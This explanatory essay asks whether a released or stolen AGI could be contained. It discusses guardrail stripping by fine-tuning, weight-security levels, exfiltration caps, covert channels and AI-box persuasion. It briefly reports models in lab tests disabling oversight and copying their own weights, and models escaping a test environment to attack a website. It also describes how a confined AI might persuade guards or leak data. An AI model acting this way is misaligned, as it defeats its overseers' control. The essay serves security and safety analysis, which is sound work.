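# Whether a widely released artificial general intelligence could be contained, and which guardrails survive release or breach

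## Model weights, guardrails and the argument that release ends control

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with some code for running it. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well at its tasks. The weights then determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model. This ability underlies a dispute about containment, which means keeping an AI system, its weights and its effects within limits that people set and can enforce. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that people would permanently lose containment once artificial general intelligence (AGI) became widely available, whether its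 developer published the weights or a thief took them. Many people accept only part of his argument.

Running a model requires its weights, its architecture (the code specifying its structure) and inference code, which runs the trained model, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The inference code is a small obstacle because a programmer or even a chatbot can write it, and it need not match the developer's own. The weights are the expensive part to produce, though copying them costs almost nothing. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

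The same assessment sets out a scale of access. It starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by models that people use through an app, models that programmers can call from their own software, and models that customers may adapt through the developer's service. All of these are closed models, because the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners. Those that outsiders can use over the internet are also hosted models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights don't publish their training data and training code.

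Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, at a small fraction of the original training cost. People use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and developers use it to teach a model to refuse requests such as one for a bomb design. The procedure works the same way whoever runs it and whatever the examples contain.

AGI here means an AI system that works autonomously and performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as a human expert. Aguirre quotes two other definitions. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, requires only a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can. A system could meet Legg's definition and still do nothing until someone gave it an instruction. Autonomy matters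 because some steps of Aguirre's argument apply to any very capable model, while others apply only to autonomous ones.

### Guardrails inside the weights and guardrails around the model

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Some guardrails are built into the weights and are copied with them. Others are measures a company applies around the model while it runs on machines the company controls.

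The guardrails inside the weights are trained refusals, which are more familiar, and gaps in knowledge, which a developer creates by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rate such gaps as one of the most durable defences, reasoning that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never had. They add that a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Results so far are uneven. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering out whole scientific domains has produced lasting gaps in a model's knowledge, while filtering for simpler tendencies such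 as toxicity has not, and that one attempt at filtering did little for gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025.

A company that hosts its model has more safeguards available outside the model itself. Filters check what users send and what the model returns. Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and the company can check customers' identities and close accounts. It can also patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

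Release removes nearly all of this second group at once, because each measure depends on the developer standing between the user and the model. Anyone who holds the weights can choose not to run the filter. Seger and colleagues found that deleting a single line of inference code removed the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable. A filter shipped with the weights still prevents accidents and deters unskilled users, as Tse and colleagues point out, and websites that host models can take down copies.

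Guardrails on closed models can also be broken, but the developer is better able to recover. Users jailbreak these models by writing prompts that trick them into giving forbidden answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's trained protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But a developer who runs such a service can inspect the training examples customers submit and repair the model afterwards, which nobody can do for model weights on someone else's disk.

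### Aguirre's argument

Aguirre is a cosmologist by training, whom AI Frontiers lists as executive director of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. His essay of August 2025 is a piece of advocacy and does not number its steps. Laid out in order, they come to this:

1. Developers will release AGI openly, or its weights will get out through a leak, a theft or the system's own action.
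2. Copies will spread to a great many users, because software is easy to copy and this software would be very useful.
3. The kind of training that installs guardrails can also strip them away, cheaply.
4. Somebody will strip them, whether to get work out of the system that it would otherwise refuse or "just for the lulz".
5. An AGI without guardrails will serve any user for any purpose, and it may also pursue aims of its own, for which it would gather resources and protect and improve itself.
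6. Nobody will be able to recall it or turn it off.

From this he concludes that people should not develop AGI "until and unless it can definitely be kept under control".

Aguirre qualifies the essay's argument in two ways. He says that availability undermines guardrails for AI "that is anything like today's", which leaves open the possibility of a future design whose safeguards hold. He also says that humans could in principle build AGI and stay in charge, through a cooperative international effort very unlike the present race between companies.

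The conclusion is also stronger than the usual one in debates about open weights. Aguirre asks developers not to build AGI, rather than just to keep its weights private, because they could lose the weights against their will in a breach. A reader who thinks a company can guard an AGI well enough could accept everything else on the list and conclude only that developers should not publish the weights.

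The evidence for the prediction that someone will publish AGI consists of companies' stated intentions, which have changed over time. Aguirre relied on Mark Zuckerberg's declaration in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and on a similar statement from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yet Zuckerberg had already begun to hedge some weeks before Aguirre's essay appeared, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. In April 2026 Meta planned to keep its next models closed at first, partly because of safety risks, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. By August Fortune (2026) was reporting that the company planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages that summer, first to vetted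 security partners for testing, then through wider hosted access, and finally as published weights. None of these models is AGI, and a company might behave differently with one that was, but the prediction requires only one company to publish.

Aguirre writes of a strong record of models "being copied, leaked, or stolen". In 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they leaked onto the open internet within about a week. Theft is harder to document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025.

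The next three steps, up to the removal of the guardrails, rest on what people have already done with current models. Copies of the weights spread, and fine-tuning strips refusals. Aguirre gives the example of Llama 2, whose safety training was removed for about $200 in server fees. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so it seems safe to predict that someone will try. Extending this to AGI is an inference, but a modest one if AGI consists of weights that respond to training as current weights do.

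Someone who has a model's file may still be unable to run it, a limit on the spread of copies that the essay omits. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that these actors can strip a model of its guardrails and publish the result, which less skilled people then need only download.

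The step about what an unguarded AGI would do combines a well-supported claim with a speculative one. Present models already show, at their level of ability, that a model stripped of its guardrails will serve any user. Casper and colleagues cite modified image models, now the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. The claim that an AGI would pursue aims of its own concerns a system that does not exist, and the only evidence for it is the laboratory hints discussed below. The final step also mixes present fact with forecast. No developer can recall published weights today, but the claim that nobody could switch off an AGI at work in the world is a forecast that depends on whether the system could sustain itself.

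### Earlier versions of the argument

Most of this argument was in print before 2025. Seger and colleagues, a large group convened around the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out its core in 2023. They wrote that once a developer publishes a model, it cannot undo the release, and there is no reliable way to stop others from circumventing the safeguards. Others can also fine-tune the model to give it harmful abilities it lacked, so a safety test done before release is weak evidence about the versions that will circulate afterwards. They also expected leaks to be frequent.

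Supporters of openness often appeal to the history of software. Openness has on the whole made ordinary software safer, because many people look for bugs and the fixes go out to everyone. Seger and colleagues thought that highly capable models would be different, because their flaws take long research to understand and often have no neat fix, and a malicious user has every reason not to install one. They concluded that some models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but might become safe to publish later as society's defences improve. They recommended staged release and supervised access for researchers, and did not ask anyone to stop building models.

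An early-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, shifted the emphasis from misuse to loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against the wishes of everyone, including the person running them. The post points out that research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and will take at least basic precautions. If anyone can download a model, some operators will take none. The post gives a small but real example of such an operator. In April 2023 an anonymous developer told an early framework for autonomous agents to destroy humanity, though it did no serious damage.

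The post argues against a view its author encountered among researchers in 2024. On this view, a few companies hold the most capable models, any loss of control will appear there first, and the world will then have time to stop further open releases. The author doubts nearly every step. Companies might not report what they saw. Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning and would argue over the evidence. Some developers would keep publishing models regardless, and legislatures have not committed to intervening. A ban would have to hold worldwide, take effect before open models caught up with closed ones, which they trail by a year or less, and perhaps rely on surveillance that few would accept. The author said they did not favour such a ban.

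Tse and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. Their framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks from open release, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private. One of the two organisations behind the framework is in the business of publishing weights, which is a reason for some caution, but their description of the evidence seems accurate. The LessWrong author relies mainly on laboratory tests, such as one from December 2024 in which several leading models, placed in situations designed to encourage scheming, tried to disable oversight or to copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server. Those tests are relevant to whether models might misbehave at all. Four of the five models that the researchers named as capable of such scheming were closed, and the test does not compare a closed deployment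 with an open one. The author's case that open release is worse rests on the risk of a careless operator, which is a reasonable argument but not empirical evidence.

### The comparison with invasive species

Aguirre likens a released AGI to the cane toad, the zebra mussel and kudzu, species that people brought to places where little limited their spread. Sugar growers introduced the toad to Australia to eat beetles, and ships accidentally carried the mussel to North America in ballast water. He argues that species are invasive when they can acquire resources, protect themselves and multiply, and that an AGI would be able to do all three in a hospitable digital environment.

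Parts of the comparison fit well. A single introduction can be enough, and the outcome is the same whether or not it was deliberate. Whoever made the introduction has no more power over the population afterwards than anyone else, and a developer is in the same position after release.

The comparison is weaker on resources. A toad lives on what it finds, while a large model needs expensive chips that belong to somebody, use a lot of power and cost money to run. Aguirre answers that an AGI could earn money and rent servers on its own, but the comparison then depends on an ability that has to be shown separately. A file of weights does nothing unless it is run, and present-day models spread like crops rather than weeds, because people want them and take the trouble to copy and run them.

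Unlike kudzu, a released AGI would face opponents that could study it and plan, because companies and governments would be running other AI systems, some probably stronger. A commenter under the LessWrong post, who works on techniques for controlling AI, argues that it helps if the more powerful developers have their models under control, even when others do not, because the controlled models can defend against the rest and compete with them for resources. But an AGI could also plan, redesign itself and hire people, which a cane toad cannot do. The comparison with invasive species therefore understates the danger in one respect and overstates it in others. It supports the claim that release is irreversible much better than the claim that humans would lose.

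### Three separate claims

Discussions of open weights tend to treat three separate claims as one: that people can remove a released model's guardrails, that nobody can undo a release, and that catastrophe follows. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one could be false even if the other two were true.

The claim about guardrails is the easiest to test. It would be refuted if a developer published a capable model's weights and skilled attackers with a realistic budget could not make the model do what it was built to refuse, or could do so only by ruining the abilities that made it useful. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them onerous. The test therefore depends on how much removal costs. A guardrail that cost $200 to remove would be worth little, but if removal cost nearly as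 much as training a new model, an attacker would gain hardly anything by starting from the released one.

The claim that release is final holds for ordinary published weights. Refuting it would require a way to disable every copy, including those on machines that nobody has listed. Delisting by hosting sites falls far short of that, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it stops many casual users. Encrypted weights that run only on chips holding an authorised key might do better, but Tse and colleagues note that no one has demonstrated such schemes on a frontier model. A model that needs its developer's permission to run is also arguably not open-weight.

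The argument that release ends control may even be too mild, because a released model can become more capable after its release, as another commenter on the LessWrong post observed. When Meta published Llama 3 405B in July 2024, outsiders had no cheap way to make it reason through problems at length. By February 2025 they had one, which used about a thousand worked examples. A developer who publishes weights therefore also releases whatever capabilities later methods can draw out of them, and a test on the day of release cannot measure those capabilities.

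The claim of catastrophe has the least evidence for or against it, and many people reject it while accepting the other two. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration examined open weights in 2024 and found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It reached this finding partly because it considered marginal risk, which is only the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This measure is sensible for a single release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

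Aguirre's essay describes a gradual loss of human influence, and in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking he said that putting a dangerous capability online does not instantly lead to disaster. He argued that very few people want to commit mass murder, but if more and more people gain the means, eventually someone who wants to will be able to.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the most direct case against the third claim in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He concedes that open-weight AI is beyond central control and that anyone can retrain it to do harm. But closed models were then about six months ahead of open ones, which he argues gives their developers time to warn and prepare. He adds that governments that ignore approaching dangers tend to react strongly to the first real damage. In his view, AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand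 times more effective, and a small attack at the earlier stage would bring a ban. He acknowledges the best objection, that attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that no small attack may happen in between. He also says this argument does not apply to takeover by a superintelligent system, because a clever adversary would stay quiet until it was ready.

Refuting the third claim outright would require a long period in which very capable stripped models were widely used and the harm stayed within what defenders could handle. Years of experience with stripped chatbots provide some evidence of this kind, but it is weak because an AGI could do so much more. Showing that an AGI at large could not keep itself running would refute the part of the claim about rogue systems, but not the part about human misuse. Alexander's reliance on a ban after the first attack also has a gap, because he grants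 that release is irreversible. A ban can stop the next release, but the model used in the attack would still be on every disk that held it before the ban.

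## How well the weights of a closed model can be guarded

Aguirre's case against building even a closed AGI depends largely on how likely its developer is to lose control of the weights. Those with a reason to steal them include criminals who could sell or ransom them, competitors, employees with a grievance, and intelligence agencies that want the capability without paying for the training.

The main reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, among them national security officials and security staff at AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups. Several groups are ordinary computer crime: running malicious code through a software flaw, stealing a password, bypassing access controls, or finding a poorly protected copy of the weights. In others,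 an attacker may bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, compromise a supplier or enter the building. The most capable states can also eavesdrop on networks and reach computers that have no internet connection. The remaining group exploits AI systems themselves and includes distillation, which copies a model's abilities from its outputs without access to the weights. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

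Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods, though mostly not against AI companies. RAND lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. The experts also scored how feasible each method was for different classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. A company could therefore keep criminals out for years without learning whether it had any defence against a state using those eight.

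### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker a system should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
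| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep data encrypted during use; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

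The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 covers the kind of operation that leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the few operations they prioritize. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level covers, but it is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

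The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. There is little public evidence to settle this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

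### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic guards the weights of its stronger models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which aims to stop most non-state thieves, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". These insiders are the people best placed to copy the weights, and Anthropic defines them as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

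The report lists ten notable controls. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved programs, employees log in with a physical key, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The network rejects commands from unapproved locations, even if a thief sends them with valid credentials.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, kept the same scope. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company admitted that no frontier developer can yet withstand the excluded attackers. Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, because its computing capacity is spreading across providers whose security varies and models are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and measures against distillation also make it harder to use a model without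 its safeguards, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

Anthropic recommends more to the industry than it has achieved itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company's policy names SL4 as the industry standard and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objected to the exclusion of states. By then Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased internal model, known only as Model 2, and Mowshowitz thought its theft would be extremely bad. A developer's most capable model may be unreleased, and it needs guarding as soon as it exists.

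In 2026 OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For work on such models, OpenAI required isolated testing, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It did so after other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). This list of measures does not show which attackers they would stop.

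In 2025, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, reviewed the companies' security commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind's published plan called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework at the time did not commit to any concrete security measures.

One outside assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. That may be generous, at least for Anthropic, because SL3 is supposed to cover insiders and Anthropic leaves out those with the most access. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as the machines of the cloud providers that host them. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so to keep its promise of protection against corporate espionage, it would have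 to withstand spies inside those companies. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, finds that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, although security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset.

### Limits on outgoing data

One of Anthropic's ten controls limits how fast data can leave the sensitive parts of its network. Such a cap exploits a difference in size. The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, while the answers it sends to users are short. The time needed to copy the file out is:

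transfer time in seconds = 8 × number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

The parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, about 9.3 days, so the security team has more than a week to notice a steady flow of data to an unauthorized destination.

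A line of 10 megabits per second can still serve 2,500 people at once, since it carries about 1.25 million characters of plain text a second, or 500 for each person. A popular service has far more users than that and needs many such lines, so the total capacity across every exit matters. Ten lines could together carry the terabyte in about 22 hours. Storing each parameter less precisely also shrinks the file, though it somewhat reduces the model's quality.

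RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND includes a cap at SL4 and requires hardware to enforce it, since an intruder who controls a machine can switch off a limit set in software. When Anthropic announced ASL-3 in May 2025, it expected the limits to be low enough that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. In its February 2026 report, the company claimed only that the controls make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

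A cap is only as useful as the monitoring that accompanies it. According to RAND, most sophisticated intruders stay in a network undiscovered for years, so a delay of nine days matters little to them. The cap also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, or protect a copy on another company's servers. An intruder who can send the model instructions may not need to take the weights.

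### Leaks and thefts so far

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited the LLaMA leak of 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of an early customer. In both cases, someone outside the company who already had legitimate access to the file passed it on. These cases are strong evidence about the risk of sharing weights with partners, but they provide little evidence about the risk to a developer who shares them with nobody.

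Intruders have reached other parts of AI companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not generally released. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get the weights, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

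As of 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. This is stronger evidence that criminals and activists haven't stolen any than that intelligence agencies haven't. Criminals would have to offer stolen weights for sale, and activists would probably post them, but an agency gains most by keeping the theft secret. The company may also not detect the theft, or may prefer not to announce it.

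### Progress towards SL5 and what it costs

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the one to two years in which powerful AI might arrive, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, chiefly to measure how much productivity it would lose, but had done much less on physical security. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, and aims to finish a broader programme to harden its systems by July 2027. The same roadmap calls it plausible that AI could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on its own dates a model this capable, and therefore worth stealing, could exist some months before the security programme is complete.

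The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), from the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which developers must plan years ahead. The group wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt it now. Nevo made a similar case for readiness in 2025, proposing a national programme that would start with small pilot facilities and move to full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo thought the US government would have to lead, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and loses ground to its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security.

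RAND has since become more optimistic about guarding finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that operators could build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that the critical components behave as specified. This is compatible with RAND's 2024 verdict because the facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Such a facility could hold an AGI that a government used sparingly, but it could not support a consumer service with hundreds of millions of users, and it would not protect the model during training.

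Training is difficult to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and very large numbers of chips constantly exchange data. If nobody can secure the network links between sites, staff would have to carry the data on physical media, which the SL5 Task Force says could rule out training across several sites. A company that accepted this limit would compete against others that had not.

Restricting staff access also makes research harder. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests a compromise in which many researchers work with the weights through software that lets them run experiments but not copy the file. This seems the most promising way to limit the disruption, though each such tool gives attackers another target to probe.

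RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, some of which is harder to guard than any file because a person can pass it on in a brief conversation. To protect this knowledge, a laboratory would have to restrict what its researchers tell each other, and research depends on that exchange.

Secrecy also makes a developer harder to check. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of its August report, and the commentary on that report notes that readers cannot tell which six. There is good reason to withhold them, since they could help thieves, but outsiders must then take the company's word about the weaknesses. Independent evaluators need deep access to examine a model properly, but each is another person who might leak or whom a spy might approach. A company where only thirty people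 could see what its AGI was doing would be harder to spy on, but it would also have fewer potential whistleblowers if those thirty misused it.

### Would the weights of an AGI get out?

Future security may be much better than today's, but attackers are improving too. A model with Astra's hacking ability would greatly help a thief who got around its safeguards. But a laboratory has people watching its network, and it can use its best model to look for flaws in its own systems before any outsider has that model. OpenAI argues that such models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Nevo worries that defenders adopt new tools slowly, because they must evaluate them, get approval and coordinate, whereas an attacker can start using them at once.

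Aguirre's premise requires only one security failure, at any laboratory and at any time. If each of *n* developers has the same independent chance *p* of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With five developers and five years, an annual risk of 1% for each gives about a 22% chance of a loss, and an annual risk of 5% gives about 72%. Nobody has measured *p*, so these figures are only illustrations. Real risks are also not independent, because developers share suppliers and cloud providers and one state may target them all. Even so, the calculation shows why security that is adequate for one company may not be enough for the whole industry, and why the number of developers who hold an AGI matters as well as how well each one guards it.

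Losing the weights would not necessarily make them widely available, however, and Aguirre's essay does not address this difference. The attackers whom laboratories admit they cannot stop are mainly states, and a state that stole an AGI would have strong reasons to keep it to itself. It could remove the guardrails and use the system against its rivals, which would be dangerous, but the public would not have a copy. The weights would spread further only if the thief published them or lost them in turn. The second is a serious possibility, because the thief's own staff could leak them, other states would try to steal them, and the original developer would have no control over how well the thief guarded them.

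## Whether a running AGI can be confined

Even if a developer kept its AGI's weights from being stolen, it would still have to run the AGI, and a running system can affect the world through any connection it has. Computer scientists were studying a version of this problem for ordinary programs fifty years ago.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files, but the program needs the data it works on and might pass that data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent this. A solution must hold for any program, including one written to defeat it, but it need not keep every program useful once confined.

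Lampson found that a program can leak data by leaving it in storage that someone else reads later, or by hiding it in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. The subtlest leaks use covert channels, which are side effects that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program that alternates between heavy and light work changes how fast the whole computer runs, and another program can read those changes as a signal. Suitable coding makes even the faintest signal reliable, though perhaps very slow.

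Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even routine operating system services can carry a signal. The alternative is to trust the operating system, list every channel and control each one. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where a covert channel is impractical to close, the operator can limit how much information it carries.

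For an AGI, such a limit would prevent the loss of its weights much better than it would prevent harmful advice. A thousand-word answer carries about 48,000 bits, so sending out one terabyte of weights through such answers alone would take about 167 million of them, and somebody would have to collect and assemble them all. But a single false sentence could persuade an engineer to disconnect an alarm. Lampson worried about data reaching an accomplice outside, but an AGI might not need one if its answers could influence the people who read them.

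### Usefulness against sealing

According to a well-known philosophical argument, nobody can seal an AI completely and still benefit from it. People must at least observe the system, and what they observe affects them. They also control whether it stays confined, so a system that understood them well enough could give them reasons to let it out, perhaps by describing the diseases it would cure with access to a laboratory. Keeping the system ignorant of human beings would make this harder, but developers have already given up that precaution by training current models on enormous amounts of human writing.

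The argument against confinement is strongest for a system far beyond human ability, which could work out exactly what would persuade its guards. An AGI that only matched human experts would be in a weaker position, since expert human persuaders often fail. At that level, the argument establishes a trade-off, since each new connection makes the system more useful but harder to confine. People might still be able to confine early systems while studying them, even if the same methods would fail on later ones.

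One compromise is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The risk depends largely on whether people can check an answer before they act on it. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. A drug design or a very long program is much harder to check, and people who follow such an answer are carrying out the system's plan. Customers also want agents that do the work themselves, which an oracle cannot do.

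In 2002, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of role-played games to test whether a human guard would release a confined AI. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the guard. The volunteers released it in three of five games. This shows that a guard can give in, but it proves little else, because there were only five games, the volunteers were self-selected, and the players kept the conversations private. The games also did not resemble a laboratory in which several people must agree before anyone changes the system's access.

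### A theorem about harmful programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that it is mathematically impossible to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They model it as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They define the machine as containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans and otherwise lets it act.

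The proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

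Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes, and returns "true" exactly when running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any computation T with any input I. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms humans.
3. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
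4. Apply the detector to HaltHarm. The result is "true" exactly when T halts on I.
5. The detector would thus decide the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such detector exists.

In symbols, the fourth step is:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

This result applies to a superintelligence if it can run any program a computer can run, on inputs of any complexity, and can take at least one harmful action in finite time. A controller that stopped all harmful behaviour and allowed everything else cannot exist either, because it would need the perfect detector.

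### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but it defines containment much more strictly than usual, requiring that the controller never stop a harmless program. Without that requirement the theorem no longer applies, because a controller could refuse every program. A less drastic controller could refuse any program that contains the harmful instruction unless somebody supplies a proof that the program never reaches it. This controller would wrongly reject some versions of HaltHarm that run forever, but it would never approve a harmful program.

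Such caution is hard to apply to an AGI, whose actions might consist of sentences and computer code. The harm may not lie in any single instruction, and a controller strict enough to be safe might reject almost everything useful. This is a serious practical objection, but it comes from the trade-off between keeping an AGI useful and keeping it sealed, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

The proof also assumes that isolation works, because its third step requires that T cannot affect the world while it runs. The theorem therefore limits what a detector can predict, but gives no reason to think that a physical barrier would fail. An operator can disconnect a network cable or cut the power without predicting what the program would have done.

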